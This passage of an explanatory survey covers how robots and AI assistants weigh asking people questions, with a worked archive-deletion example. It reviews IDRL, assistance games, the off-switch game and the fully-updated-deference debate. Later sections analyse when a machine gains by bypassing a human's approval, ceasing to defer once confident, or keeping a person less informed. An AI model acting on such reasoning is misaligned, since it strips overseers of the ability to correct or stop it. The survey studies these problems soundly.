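Information gain ignores the decision, as the archive example showed. The rule that Cohn and colleagues use, expected myopic gain, applies the value of information to policies. Let π₀ be the best policy before asking, πᵣ the best policy after reply r, and V(π | r) the expected return of policy π under the updated belief. The rule picks the question that maximizes

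Σᵣ p(r | q) × [V(πᵣ | r) − V(π₀ | r)].

The second part averages to the expected return of acting without asking, so this is the VoI formula with policies in place of actions. ("Myopic" means that it looks only one question ahead.)

Cohn and colleagues compared expected myopic gain with active sampling, a 2009 rule under which the robot asks what the person would do in the state where it is least sure of the best action. They used a grid of 441 cells and 2,500 candidate reward functions, each placing two goals, two puddles or one of each. Expected myopic gain did best on the first question, as the theory requires. It usually stayed ahead over five questions because it concentrated on the cells that most affected the robot's return. With one setting of the discount factor (the number by which each step of delay multiplies a reward), active sampling overtook it on the fourth and fifth questions.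 Neither rule plans ahead, so either can produce the better sequence of questions.

Computing time was a bigger problem, because expected myopic gain has to find a new policy for each possible reply. It took about 200 times as long as active sampling to evaluate a question. In a driving simulation where both rules had the same time to choose a question, expected myopic gain did better only when that time was at least three seconds. The best solution was a hybrid that used active sampling to make a shortlist and expected myopic gain to choose from it.

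Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, avoid most of this delay by doing the hard computation before the robot starts work. They train it on many versions of its task, each with a different reward function, and store what every action is worth under each version. During the task, the robot averages these stored values instead of finding new policies. It asks the person to compare two actions when the value of asking exceeds a threshold. In a driving simulation, the robot scored higher and asked fewer questions than systems that asked at random or when they were most uncertain.

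The averaging is approximate because each stored value assumes that the robot will act perfectly for that version of the task from the next step onwards, as if it were about to learn which version it faces. This makes acting without asking look better than it is. But the method also assumes that the robot will have no later chance to ask, which makes asking now look more valuable. Myers and colleagues suggest that the two errors may partly cancel out. The method worked well in their tests, but they don't prove that it will work well in general.

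### Looking for large possible losses

Another way to save computing time is to look for places where the current policy could be badly wrong. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) sample reward functions from the belief and calculate how much the current policy would lose under each one, starting from each state. For each state, they take a high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th, and the robot asks for help in the state where this figure is largest. It stops asking when the figure is below a chosen limit in every state. Whoever sets the limit has to decide how much loss is tolerable, which is easier to think about than a limit in bits.

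In one test, this rule took 0.01 seconds to choose a question. A rule that used information gain took 866 seconds, but its questions were more informative. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out another weakness of the faster rule. A large possible loss from one state may come from a choice the robot makes much later on its route, in which case the robot would do better to ask about that choice.

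The maximum-regret rule of Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, uses possible losses to choose a comparison. It looks for two hypotheses, h and h′, that are both plausible and whose best actions, a and a′, would each be a serious mistake if the other hypothesis were true. In the notation of the archive example, it maximizes

p(h) × p(h′) × [U(a, h) − U(a′, h) + U(a′, h′) − U(a, h′)],

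and asks the person to choose between a and a′. For H1 and H2, this gives 0.6 × 0.2 × (2 + 48) = 6. For H2 and H3, it gives 0.2 × 0.2 × (48 + 8) = 2.24. For H1 and H3 it gives 0, because deletion is best under both. The assistant would therefore ask the family to choose between deleting the folder and moving it. If they answer truthfully, this question separates H2 from the other hypotheses and has the full VoI of 2.8.

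In Wilde and colleagues' simulations, the rule led to faster learning than one that minimized entropy, and its questions were easier for the simulated users to answer. The researchers had not yet tested it on people. The rule also requires computing the best trajectory for every reward function under consideration, which is hard for complicated robots. And because it compares only trajectories that are best under one of those reward functions, it can't be used to ask about the parts of a trajectory separately.

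### Information Directed Reward Learning

Robots can often ask fewer questions by ignoring whatever their plausible policies have in common. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for someone in a small grid with walls and can take only four steps. More food is always better, but the robot doesn't know how much the person likes the cherry, the pear, the apple or the corn. It can ask the person to rate any item.

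The robot needs to ask only two questions, one about the apple and one about the corn. Only two routes could be best, and the robot can work out that both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear. A system that tried to learn all the ratings equally well would ask four questions.

Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) applies this idea to larger problems:

1. It draws a reward function at random from the belief, finds a policy that is approximately best for it, and repeats this to build up a set of plausible policies. Drawing from the belief in this way is known as Thompson sampling.
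2. For every pair of these policies, it calculates how uncertain it is about the difference between their returns. It selects the pair with the most uncertain difference, as measured by entropy.
3. It asks the question that gives the most information about this difference.
4. It updates the belief and starts again. After the last question, it plans a policy for the average reward function.

Suppose one route collects the apple and the other the corn, and the robot's uncertainty about each item's rating is independent and has a variance of 1. The difference between the routes' returns has a variance of 2. Learning the exact rating of the cherry leaves this variance at 2, because the cherry adds the same amount to both returns. Learning the exact rating of the apple reduces it to 1, and learning that of the corn as well reduces it to 0.

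Lindner and colleagues considered choosing the question whose answer would give the most information about which policy is best. But there are usually far too many policies to assign a probability to each. How much better one policy is than another also matters more than which is best, so a robot doesn't need to distinguish between two policies that do almost equally well.

How well IDRL captures that size depends on how it measures uncertainty. In the archive example, the plausible actions are deleting the folder and moving it. Deleting scores 2 points more than moving under H1, 48 points less under H2 and 8 points more under H3. Entropy treats these as three distinct values regardless of how far apart they are, so step 3 would pick "Is space all that matters?", the question with the lowest VoI in the earlier comparison. Variance accounts for the distances, and falls from about 430 before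 asking to an average of about 5 after the question about records, compared with 314 after the question about space. In most of their experiments, Lindner and colleagues modeled all uncertainty with normal distributions, for which minimizing entropy and minimizing variance lead to the same question.

### How well IDRL worked

The clearest results come from experiments with two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of movement. After 20 ratings, Lindner and colleagues measured the regret of the policy each method had learned.

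| Method | Regret: Swimmer | Regret: Ant |
|---|---|---|
| IDRL, new plausible policies after each question | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, plausible policies chosen once at the start | 7.6 | 12 |
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Clips expected to beat the best rating so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Information gain about the whole reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |

Choosing questions by information gain did worse than choosing them at random on both robots. The questions covered the whole corridor, including stretches that made no difference to the policy. With IDRL, the questions were first about clips near the start, then about later stretches as the robot learned to reach them. IDRL found much better policies, though the reward function it learned was not necessarily more accurate overall.

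IDRL's advantage was smaller in a simple driving simulation, where it did only slightly better than information gain. Lindner and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on eight standard movement tasks, with 1,400 comparisons for each. It learned faster on average, but did worse than random questions in a few tasks, including HalfCheetah, which simulates a running robot. They ran each task only five times, and the results also depended on which clips each method could choose from. IDRL normally had a wider choice because it could also use clips from its plausible policies. Without these extra clips, it usually did worse, but it did better on the standard swimming task.

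IDRL also takes much longer to run. The corridor experiments took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other methods. A real expert would have had to wait roughly two hours between questions. Choosing the plausible policies once at the start cut the total to 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but lost much of the benefit. The neural-network version took about 80 hours, against 20 for the others. IDRL therefore makes sense when a person's time is expensive and the questions can be hours apart. A household robot that needs an answer while it is holding the plates would do better with something like Myers and colleagues' stored values.

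### A guarantee about the learned policy

None of these results shows how many questions are enough. Bajgar and colleagues aim to guarantee that the learned policy is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its return is within ε of the best possible. Their system asks for demonstrations and chooses where each one starts.

For each state, the system compares the action in its current policy with every alternative. It labels the choice "correct" if the alternative is no better, "approximately correct" if the alternative is better by less than ε(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and "not correct" otherwise. Losses below this threshold at every step add up to less than ε, however long the task lasts. Since the true labels are unknown, the system asks for the demonstration that will give the most information about them.

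The proof shows that if no policy meets the guarantee yet, there must be a state where the current policy has at least a δ/S chance of making a serious mistake, where S is the number of states. Watching a person act in that state provides at least a certain minimum of information on average. The system's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can't go on learning at that rate forever. With A actions and an initial uncertainty of at most h_max, the expected number of demonstrations is no more than

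4 × h_max × A² × (A − 1)³ × S / [δ × (1 − e^(−β(1 − γ)ε))²].

This is the first such guarantee for demonstrators who make mistakes, but the number of demonstrations it requires is far too large to be useful for planning. For a grid of 100 cells with four possible moves, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and both ε and δ at 0.1, it requires more than a trillion. In an experiment on a grid of that size, a variant of the method met the guarantee with ε and δ at 0.1 after about 50 questions. The guarantee also assumes that the system knows β and that its prior allows for the true reward function, so it doesn't apply if the prior leaves that function out.

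The experiments suggest that focusing on the decision helps when much of the environment is irrelevant to the robot. In the 100-cell grid, the robot could start from only two cells, so it could ignore much of the grid. The variant that gave more weight to states the policy was likely to visit ended with much lower regret than a rule that maximized information about the reward function. Without this weighting, the method did no better than that rule. In a smaller grid where the robot could start anywhere, learning the reward function and learning a good policy were nearly the same task, and the two approaches did equally well. Brown and colleagues' rule roughly matched them both.

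Bajgar and colleagues also built a grid where an earlier rule fails. Under that rule, the robot asks for demonstrations where the person's actions are hardest to predict. One cell of the grid is a "jail" that the robot can never leave, so every action there has the same result. The person's choices in the jail are completely random, and the robot keeps asking about them forever. This is the same mistake as asking about 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, because the robot treats the person's indifference as something it has yet to learn.

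### Learning for more than one environment

A robot that learns only what matters for its current task may know too little for the next one. The food-collecting robot never learns whether the person likes pears, so if someone removes a wall and the pear becomes reachable, it has to ask again. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL might not be the best way to learn a reward function for use elsewhere.

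Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, show how questions about poor options can help with later tasks. In their example, Alice designs a reward function for an assistant that books flights. She adjusts it until the assistant picks the flight she wants, a $7 non-stop one. She doesn't notice that she forgot to penalize overnight flights, because the assistant hasn't picked one yet. Given a different set of flights, it books a cheap overnight one.

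Their system instead asks Alice to choose between candidate reward functions, which it selects by information gain. One candidate would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice prefers the $7 flight to both, but when she chooses the reward function that leads to the $8 flight, the system learns that she dislikes flying overnight. It might never have asked this question if it had compared only flights that were plausibly the best.

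Mindermann and colleagues tested the idea with simulated designers on flight shopping and grid navigation. They measured regret in 100 new environments after each of 20 questions. A single choice from a very large set of reward functions taught the system more at first, but a series of choices from small sets led to lower regret after as few as five questions. A choice from a large set mostly reveals which option is best in the training environment, while with small sets the designer also has to rank the other options. However, if the training set had contained no overnight flights, no question about them could have revealed Alice's view.

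Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer say what kind of similarity between reward functions matters. The designer supplies a function f(h, h′), which is high when two reward functions would lead to similar behaviour. The system then picks the question that maximizes

Σᵣ p(r | q) × E[f(h, h′) | q, r],

where h and h′ are two independent draws from the updated belief. The questions can therefore end when all the remaining reward functions behave alike, even if their weights are very different. One choice of f asks whether two reward functions rank a given set of trajectories in the same way. If those trajectories come from the environment where the robot will eventually work, the system can ask questions in one environment that prepare it for another.

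Ellis and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, the features of the trajectories had a different distribution in the new environment. In the second, the system asked about one model of robot arm feeding a patient, to prepare for a different model. In the third, it used comparisons of comments on a pet forum to learn writing standards for a philosophy forum. The method beat information gain in all three. But the researchers simulated the answers using the same reward function in both environments, so the third test doesn't show that people judge comments on the two forums by the same standards. The researchers measured how closely the learned reward function matched the true one in its predictions and rankings, but did not report how good the resulting policies were.

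Focusing on the decision may not always harm transfer. Wilde and colleagues report that measuring errors by their effect on the robot's path, rather than by the accuracy of the weights, led to better predictions in other scenarios. Features that matter in one environment often matter in the next. The risk is greatest when the new environment offers an option that makes a previously irrelevant preference important.

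The option to sell the disks unwiped, introduced earlier, has this effect in the archive example. The table gives each question's VoI with and without that option.

| Question | VoI without the sale | VoI with the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Do records matter? | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Does privacy matter? | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Is space all that matters? | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The question about space goes from least to most valuable because a "yes" would let the assistant sell the disks for 14 points instead of deleting the folder for 10. Suppose the assistant can ask only one question, and will use the answer both for the archive and for later jobs that include the option to sell. With one later job, the question about records is worth 5.6 points in total and the question about space is worth 4.8. With three later jobs, the question about records is worth 11.2 points and the question about space is worth 12. The question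 about space is the better choice when there are more than two later jobs.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that future methods could choose questions for a range of environments instead of one, as this calculation does on a small scale. Choosing questions this way requires some idea of which jobs are coming and how often. It matters most for a robot about to go somewhere nobody can answer its questions.

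## Asking, acting or waiting during a shared task

Most of the robots in the last section asked their questions first and acted afterwards. When a person and a machine work on a job together, the machine can also learn from what the person does, or it can do the parts of the job that aren't in doubt and leave the rest until later. To compare these options with asking, the machine needs a model of what both it and the person will do.

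### Assistance games

An assistance game is a cooperative game in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a set of possible reward functions with their probabilities, and a discount factor. On each turn, both players act, the state changes, and both receive the same reward. The person's policy can depend on the true reward function, while the machine's can depend only on what has happened so far. Earlier papers call the same model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

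If the machine can predict what the person would do under each value hypothesis, it no longer has to treat the game as a game. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that its problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for planning when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the reward function, and the person's actions are evidence about it. Let s be the state of the task and b the machine's belief. The value of being in that position is

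W(s, b) = maxₐ E[R + γ × W(s′, b′)],

where R is the reward for the current turn, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and b′ is the belief after the machine has applied Bayes' rule to whatever the person did. This extends the earlier calculation for planning several questions. A question is now one action among many, and the machine compares it with working, waiting and watching on the same scale.

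The extension makes planning much harder, because the machine needs a value for every combination of state and belief. If it rounds probabilities to the nearest percent, there are 5,151 possible beliefs over three hypotheses, but more than a billion trillion over twenty.

### Doing the agreed part and postponing the rest

The procedure for valuing a single question compares asking now with deciding now, but in a shared task the machine can often put off the decision. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) describes a simple case, the delayed specification assistance game, in which the machine will learn the true reward function at a known time and can learn nothing about it before then. Until that time, it should value a position by the rewards it collects on the way plus the average, over its hypotheses, of the best score it could still reach from there. An action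 that destroys options lowers this average even if it looks good under the most probable hypothesis.

Suppose the family will tell the assistant tomorrow what it cares about, and a night's delay loses 1 point because the drive is nearly full. Deleting the folder today has an expected score of 0, as before. Leaving the folder alone and acting tomorrow has an expected score of 9.6 − 1 = 8.6. The assistant could also move the folder today and delete the stored copy tomorrow if the family turns out not to want it. Under H3, a night in an outside company's archive would lose 2 points, so this plan has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.2. Asking now would raise that only to 9.6, so the question about records is now worth 0.4, down from 2.8 when the assistant had to make a single, final choice.

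Now suppose the drive also holds a few hundred exact duplicates. Deleting them is right under every hypothesis and frees enough room for the night, so leaving the folder alone no longer loses the 1 point. The assistant can then expect 9.6 if it neither asks nor touches the folder. Doing the undisputed work first reduces the loss from postponing the disputed step.

The value of waiting depends on whether the family speaks up. If there is only a one-in-four chance that they will mention the folder, and the assistant will otherwise move it tomorrow, postponing is worth 6.8 + 0.25 × 2.8 = 7.5, and asking now is worth up to 2.1. Waiting is a good substitute for asking only when the information is likely to arrive anyway and the options will still be available when it does.

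### Learning from what a person does unasked

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether a machine can learn to play an assistance game of realistic size. They used a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the person sees a plan of a house laid over the scene. Previous experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one had over 10⁴⁰⁰. Correctly placing or removing a block earns a point, and doing so incorrectly loses one. The assistant can only move, place blocks and break them, so it can't ask anything.

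Some parts of the job require less knowledge than others. Once the person has marked the outline of the foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing much about the house. Suppose the outline is 20 blocks long and the walls are equally likely to be three or four blocks high. The first three layers are right in either case, so the assistant can place 60 blocks and earn 60 points before the height matters. A block in the fourth layer has an expected score of 0. By the time the assistant gets that far, the person may have shown the height by starting on the roof, so asking about it at the start could well have been unnecessary.

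A wrong guess does little harm here, because removing a misplaced block earns back the point it lost, and the two players lose only time. In one case, the trained assistant built the walls one block too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks and the assistant then broke the others, so the person needed only a single action to correct the whole layer.

Training such an assistant proved difficult. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method of reinforcement learning, and the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, and the clearest lesson in its noisy rewards was that placing blocks loses points. It had learned to wait forever. Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess:

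1. A neural network reads the history of the session. It predicts the block at each location in the finished house and the person's next action. It also suggests moves and estimates how well the rest of the session will go.
2. A search procedure tries out sequences of moves in simulation. It uses the predicted house to score them and the predicted actions to work out what the person would do next.
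3. After each batch of sessions, the system trains the network on the real plans, the person's real actions and the results of the search.

During training, a model also plays the part of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, with an expert player helping in half of the sessions. Models that aimed only for the highest reward predicted people's actions poorly and built much faster than they did, while models that only imitated people built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, and used it to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants based on the way companies train language models. One predicted what a builder would do next and acted when its confidence was high. The other had further training to imitate the expert helper.

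| Assistant, with a simulated person | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

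This is good evidence that a machine can learn a complicated goal by watching, at least when mistakes are easy to undo, as they are with Minecraft blocks but not with a family's discarded papers. The study doesn't show when asking would have been better, because the machine couldn't ask and the participants had a fixed plan that they had no reason to change. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar game, with messages as the actions, which would reward them for asking clarifying questions, but they had not tried it.

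### Actions as signals

So far the person has built as if nobody were watching, but a person who knows that the machine is learning from them can choose actions that are easier to interpret. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hadfield-Menell reports that machines can learn substantially more efficiently from such teaching than by imitation. The machine has to expect the teaching, though, as the following small example shows.

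Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot who each add one block to a stack of two, with the person going first. The goal is either a "flat" shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a "tall" shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each incorrect block scores −1.

A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if building alone. Someone who wants the flat shape must place a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape could equally well start at the side or on top, so the robot gives each a probability of one half. Let b be the robot's initial probability for the flat shape. If the person places a block at the side, Bayes' rule raises it to

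b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

The robot will help with the flat shape only if this probability exceeds one half, which requires b to be more than one third. If b is 0.2, the probability rises only to 0.33, and the robot puts its own block on top. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot concludes that they want the tall shape and places one at the side, so it completes the tall shape either way. When b is below one third, no single move by the person can correct the robot. Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes that they never make mistakes. The figure of one third is specific to this example, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a similar ceiling exists whenever a move is among the best under more than one goal.

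Their remedy, which they call pragmatic, has the robot reason one level further:

1. It imagines a person who builds alone.
2. It imagines a literal robot watching that person, which usually makes the better move but sometimes doesn't.
3. It imagines a second person, who can predict what the literal robot will do and chooses their move accordingly.
4. It interprets the real person's move as if it came from that second person.

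Suppose b is 0.2 and the imagined robot has a moderate error rate, with β = 1 in the choice model used earlier. If the person places a block at the side, the robot would place its own there 34% of the time. If the person places a block on top, the robot would place its own on top 12% of the time. Someone who wants the flat shape therefore expects 0.68 points from starting at the side and −0.24 from starting on top. Someone who wants the tall shape expects 1.32 from the side and 1.76 from the top. The best first move now depends on which shape the person wants, so a block at the side signals the flat shape. The person loses no points by sending this signal, because either shape can still earn the full score of 2.

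Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible joint policy when each goal has its own best moves and signalling any goal involves no loss. The guarantee doesn't extend to other cases, and it also assumes that people almost always choose the better move, even when it is only slightly better.

The remedy is risky if the person isn't signalling. If b is 0.2 and the belief is accurate, the average scores are as follows.

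| | Person builds as if alone | Person chooses moves as signals |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot does worse with the first kind of person because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side, and the robot takes this as a request for the flat one. Hadfield-Menell found a more extreme version of this problem when the person is still learning what they want. Using actions purely as a code could give the best results, but they could be arbitrarily bad if the person and the robot used different codes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot at least responds to the person, who can learn to steer it. In their example, asking "Flat or tall?" would also work. The answer is worth 0.4 points to a literal robot, so asking beats guessing if the question loses fewer than 0.4 points. Asking also doesn't require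 a shared code of moves.

### Guarantees for learning together

People and machines that work together for a long time can develop a shared code. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient methods for doing this with a proven guarantee. In each round of the paper's game, the person sees their current preference, which can change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

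They measure success by assistance regret. Let V* be the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned over all the rounds, and V the total the two players actually earned. The regret is α × V* − V, where α is the fraction of the best total they aim for. If the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average reward eventually reaches at least that fraction of the best average. Their methods achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, about 63%, with regret that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the two players start with a shared rule for turning sequences of the person's actions into assistant policies, the regret grows roughly as √T.

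The problem is difficult because there are so many possible pairs of policies, about 30 billion with ten preferences and five actions for each player. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify it by using diminishing returns. The assistant's policy amounts to a set of rules such as "if the person does x, do y", with one rule for each x. For each preference, the person picks the action whose rule gives the best result. Adding a rule helps less when there are already many good ones, which is why the earlier 63% guarantee for choosing observations also applies here. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

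To coordinate, the person's method changes its plan rarely, and the assistant's method adapts quickly when it does. The guarantee therefore covers people who follow an algorithm. It also requires the assistant to see the reward after every round, and it fails if preferences can change in response to what has happened in the game. In the archive example, the assistant would need to know after each folder how many points it had earned, but the family never tells it. The worst-case bounds are also loose. If the person and the assistant have five actions each, and we ignore the constants omitted from the formulas, the first bound is uninformative for hundreds of billions of rounds and the second for nearly a hundred million.

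### Waiting for approval

A machine can also announce what it is about to do and wait for the person to allow or stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use this choice to study whether a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. The machine is considering an action worth U to the person, and doesn't know U. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, for an expected score of E[U].
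- It can switch itself off, for a score of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A person who judges correctly allows it if U is positive and switches the machine off if U is negative, so the expected score is E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. If U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. Its gain over the better of those two options is the smaller of the expected loss that the person would prevent and the expected benefit that the machine would forgo by switching itself off.

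Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. If the AI waits, the person stops the action whenever it would do harm, so the expected score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0, a gain of 0.5.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for approval | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
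| 0.9 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.85 | 9.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 9.985 | 9.99 | 0.005 |

This is Good's theorem again, with the person's decision as the free answer. Waiting helps only because that decision depends on U. If a faulty switch allowed the action at random 90% of the time, waiting would score 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65, and the machine would do better to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their machine with one that replaces its uncertainty with an average. That machine treats the action as worth exactly 8.5, so it learns nothing when a person reaches for the switch.

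The archive assistant could likewise announce that it will delete the folder unless the family objects, and use cold storage if they do. The family would object only under H2, so the expected score is 9.6, the same as for asking whether records matter. But this works only if the family sees the announcement in time, since silence from people who haven't read it would look like approval.

### Fully updated deference

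The numbers in the last column of the table shrink as the machine becomes more confident, which is the basis of the best-known objection to relying on uncertainty for safety. MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, calls this objection the problem of fully updated deference and directed it at Stuart Russell's research group at the University of California, Berkeley.

The machine defers because the person has information it lacks, which also gives it a reason to learn that information, perhaps by observing people closely for a while. Once it has learned all it can, it gains almost nothing by deferring. If each wait loses 0.1 points in delay, the machine in the example should wait when its probability is 0.9 and stop waiting when it reaches 0.99. If it has drawn the wrong conclusion, people will need the switch just when the machine no longer has a reason to let them use it.

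*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that sets out to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure which colour that is, so it has a reason to ask. But paperclips are the goal under all its hypotheses, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) on that point is zero, and it has no reason to listen when people object to paperclips altogether.

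Some defenders of the approach reply that the objection is impossible to satisfy. If a machine has reasoned well from good evidence and is 99% sure that people want something, making it wait loses 0.1 points to save an expected 0.05, so people are worse off by their own standards. They add that a machine that has learned what people want doesn't need correcting. Their reasoning is valid, but it assumes that a well-informed machine is also correct.

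That assumption fails when the truth lies outside the hypothesis set. Hadfield-Menell analyzes a robot that follows a person's orders while learning their preferences. To do better than the person's orders, the robot sometimes has to depart from them. If its model leaves out something the person cares about, there is a positive probability that it will keep taking worse actions than it could indefinitely, however much it observes. As with the missing H2, a machine that gives no probability to the −5 outcome calculates that waiting gains nothing.

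Another reply is that learning never finishes, because people change and new situations arise. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' game, for instance, the person may have a new preference every round, so the assistant always has something to learn from their actions. This gives the assistant a continuing reason to defer to the person about the preferences on its list of possibilities, but it doesn't help with the paperclips, because that list never changes.

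The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far to trust the machine's list of hypotheses and its model of people. Uncertainty gives a machine a good reason to ask while it is learning, and that reason rightly weakens as answers become predictable. Because it weakens, it can't guarantee that people will still be able to stop a machine that has learned the wrong thing. A fixed requirement for permission, like Tang and colleagues' ledger, doesn't depend on the machine's confidence. If a delay loses 0.1 points and the machine's confidence is 0.99, the requirement lowers the expected score by 0.05 points per action, which seems a small loss for anything irreversible. The off-switch argument also assumes that people judge correctly, and a later section considers people who press the switch by mistake.

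### When each side knows something the other doesn't

A person may make perfect judgments from what they know and still lack facts that the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* that the machine may then have a reason not to wait, even though both want the same thing and the machine's hypotheses are correct.

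In the main example, a person wants to delete some files on a computer that runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The AI has code for this that was written for one of the two versions, but the person doesn't know which one the AI's code is for. All four combinations of system and code are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

| | Old code | New code |
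|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the person learns nothing about the code. Running it on version 1.0 scores −1 on average, so they refuse. On version 2.0 it scores 2 on average, so they agree. Always waiting scores 1 on average across both versions.

The best plan is for the AI to run old code at once and wait for approval only when it has new code. Old code does little harm on the wrong version, and the person can now infer from being asked that the code is new, so they refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. If the AI asked every time, the person could not tell from the request whether the code was new.

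Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows, and that it never needs to defer if the AI knows everything relevant that the person knows. This again shows why deference about values fades, since an AI that has learned everything the person could tell it about their values no longer needs to defer.

Between the extremes, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two types of code, the AI does best to wait every time if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If the person can see the whole number, the AI does best to run one type of code without asking. The extra information helps both the person and the AI, raising the average score from 1 to 1.33, but the AI now bypasses the person half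 the time. Judging safety by how often the AI waits would therefore make the extra information look harmful.

Similarly, if the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to them. In the file example, saying "this code is for the new version" whenever that is true lets the person approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. But a limited increase in what the AI can say may lead it to wait less often. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which one extra possible message changes the best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting.

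Their results assume a single round, free approval and a person who makes the best use of what they know. They also analyze a person who ignores that the AI chose to ask. Giving such a person more information about the situation can lower the average score, so an AI that aimed only to raise the score could have a reason to keep that person less informed.

When the archive assistant asks to delete a folder, it should say whether it has found a backup. The family knows whether the papers matter, but if the assistant asks only "May I delete this folder?", they have to guess whether another copy exists. Adding "I found no other copy" gives them what they need to decide.

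## Clarifying questions in language-model agents

The archive assistant started with a table of hypotheses, probabilities and scores. An assistant built on a language model usually has only a request, such as "please free some space on the shared drive", and whatever it can read on the drive. It has to build the table itself from wishes and replies that people express in sentences rather than numbers. In 2026, several groups tried having a language model estimate each part of the calculation.

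### Estimating each quantity

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system called REVOIR that does this at every turn of a conversation. When the task is to answer an ambiguous question, it works like this:

1. The language model reads the conversation and writes five hypotheses about what the user means.
2. It rates each hypothesis from 0 to 10 for consistency with the conversation. Dividing each rating by the total gives the probabilities.
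3. It writes five candidate questions and, for each one, the reply that a user would give under each hypothesis.
4. After each simulated reply, it revises the hypotheses and ratings and drafts the answer it would then give.
5. It rates from 0 to 10 how well that answer serves each hypothesis. The system averages these ratings, subtracts the cost of the messages, and compares the result with the value of answering at once.

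Dong and colleagues use a similar procedure, but their model outputs the probabilities directly and does so again after each simulated reply. Both systems use a new estimate from the model instead of applying Bayes' rule.

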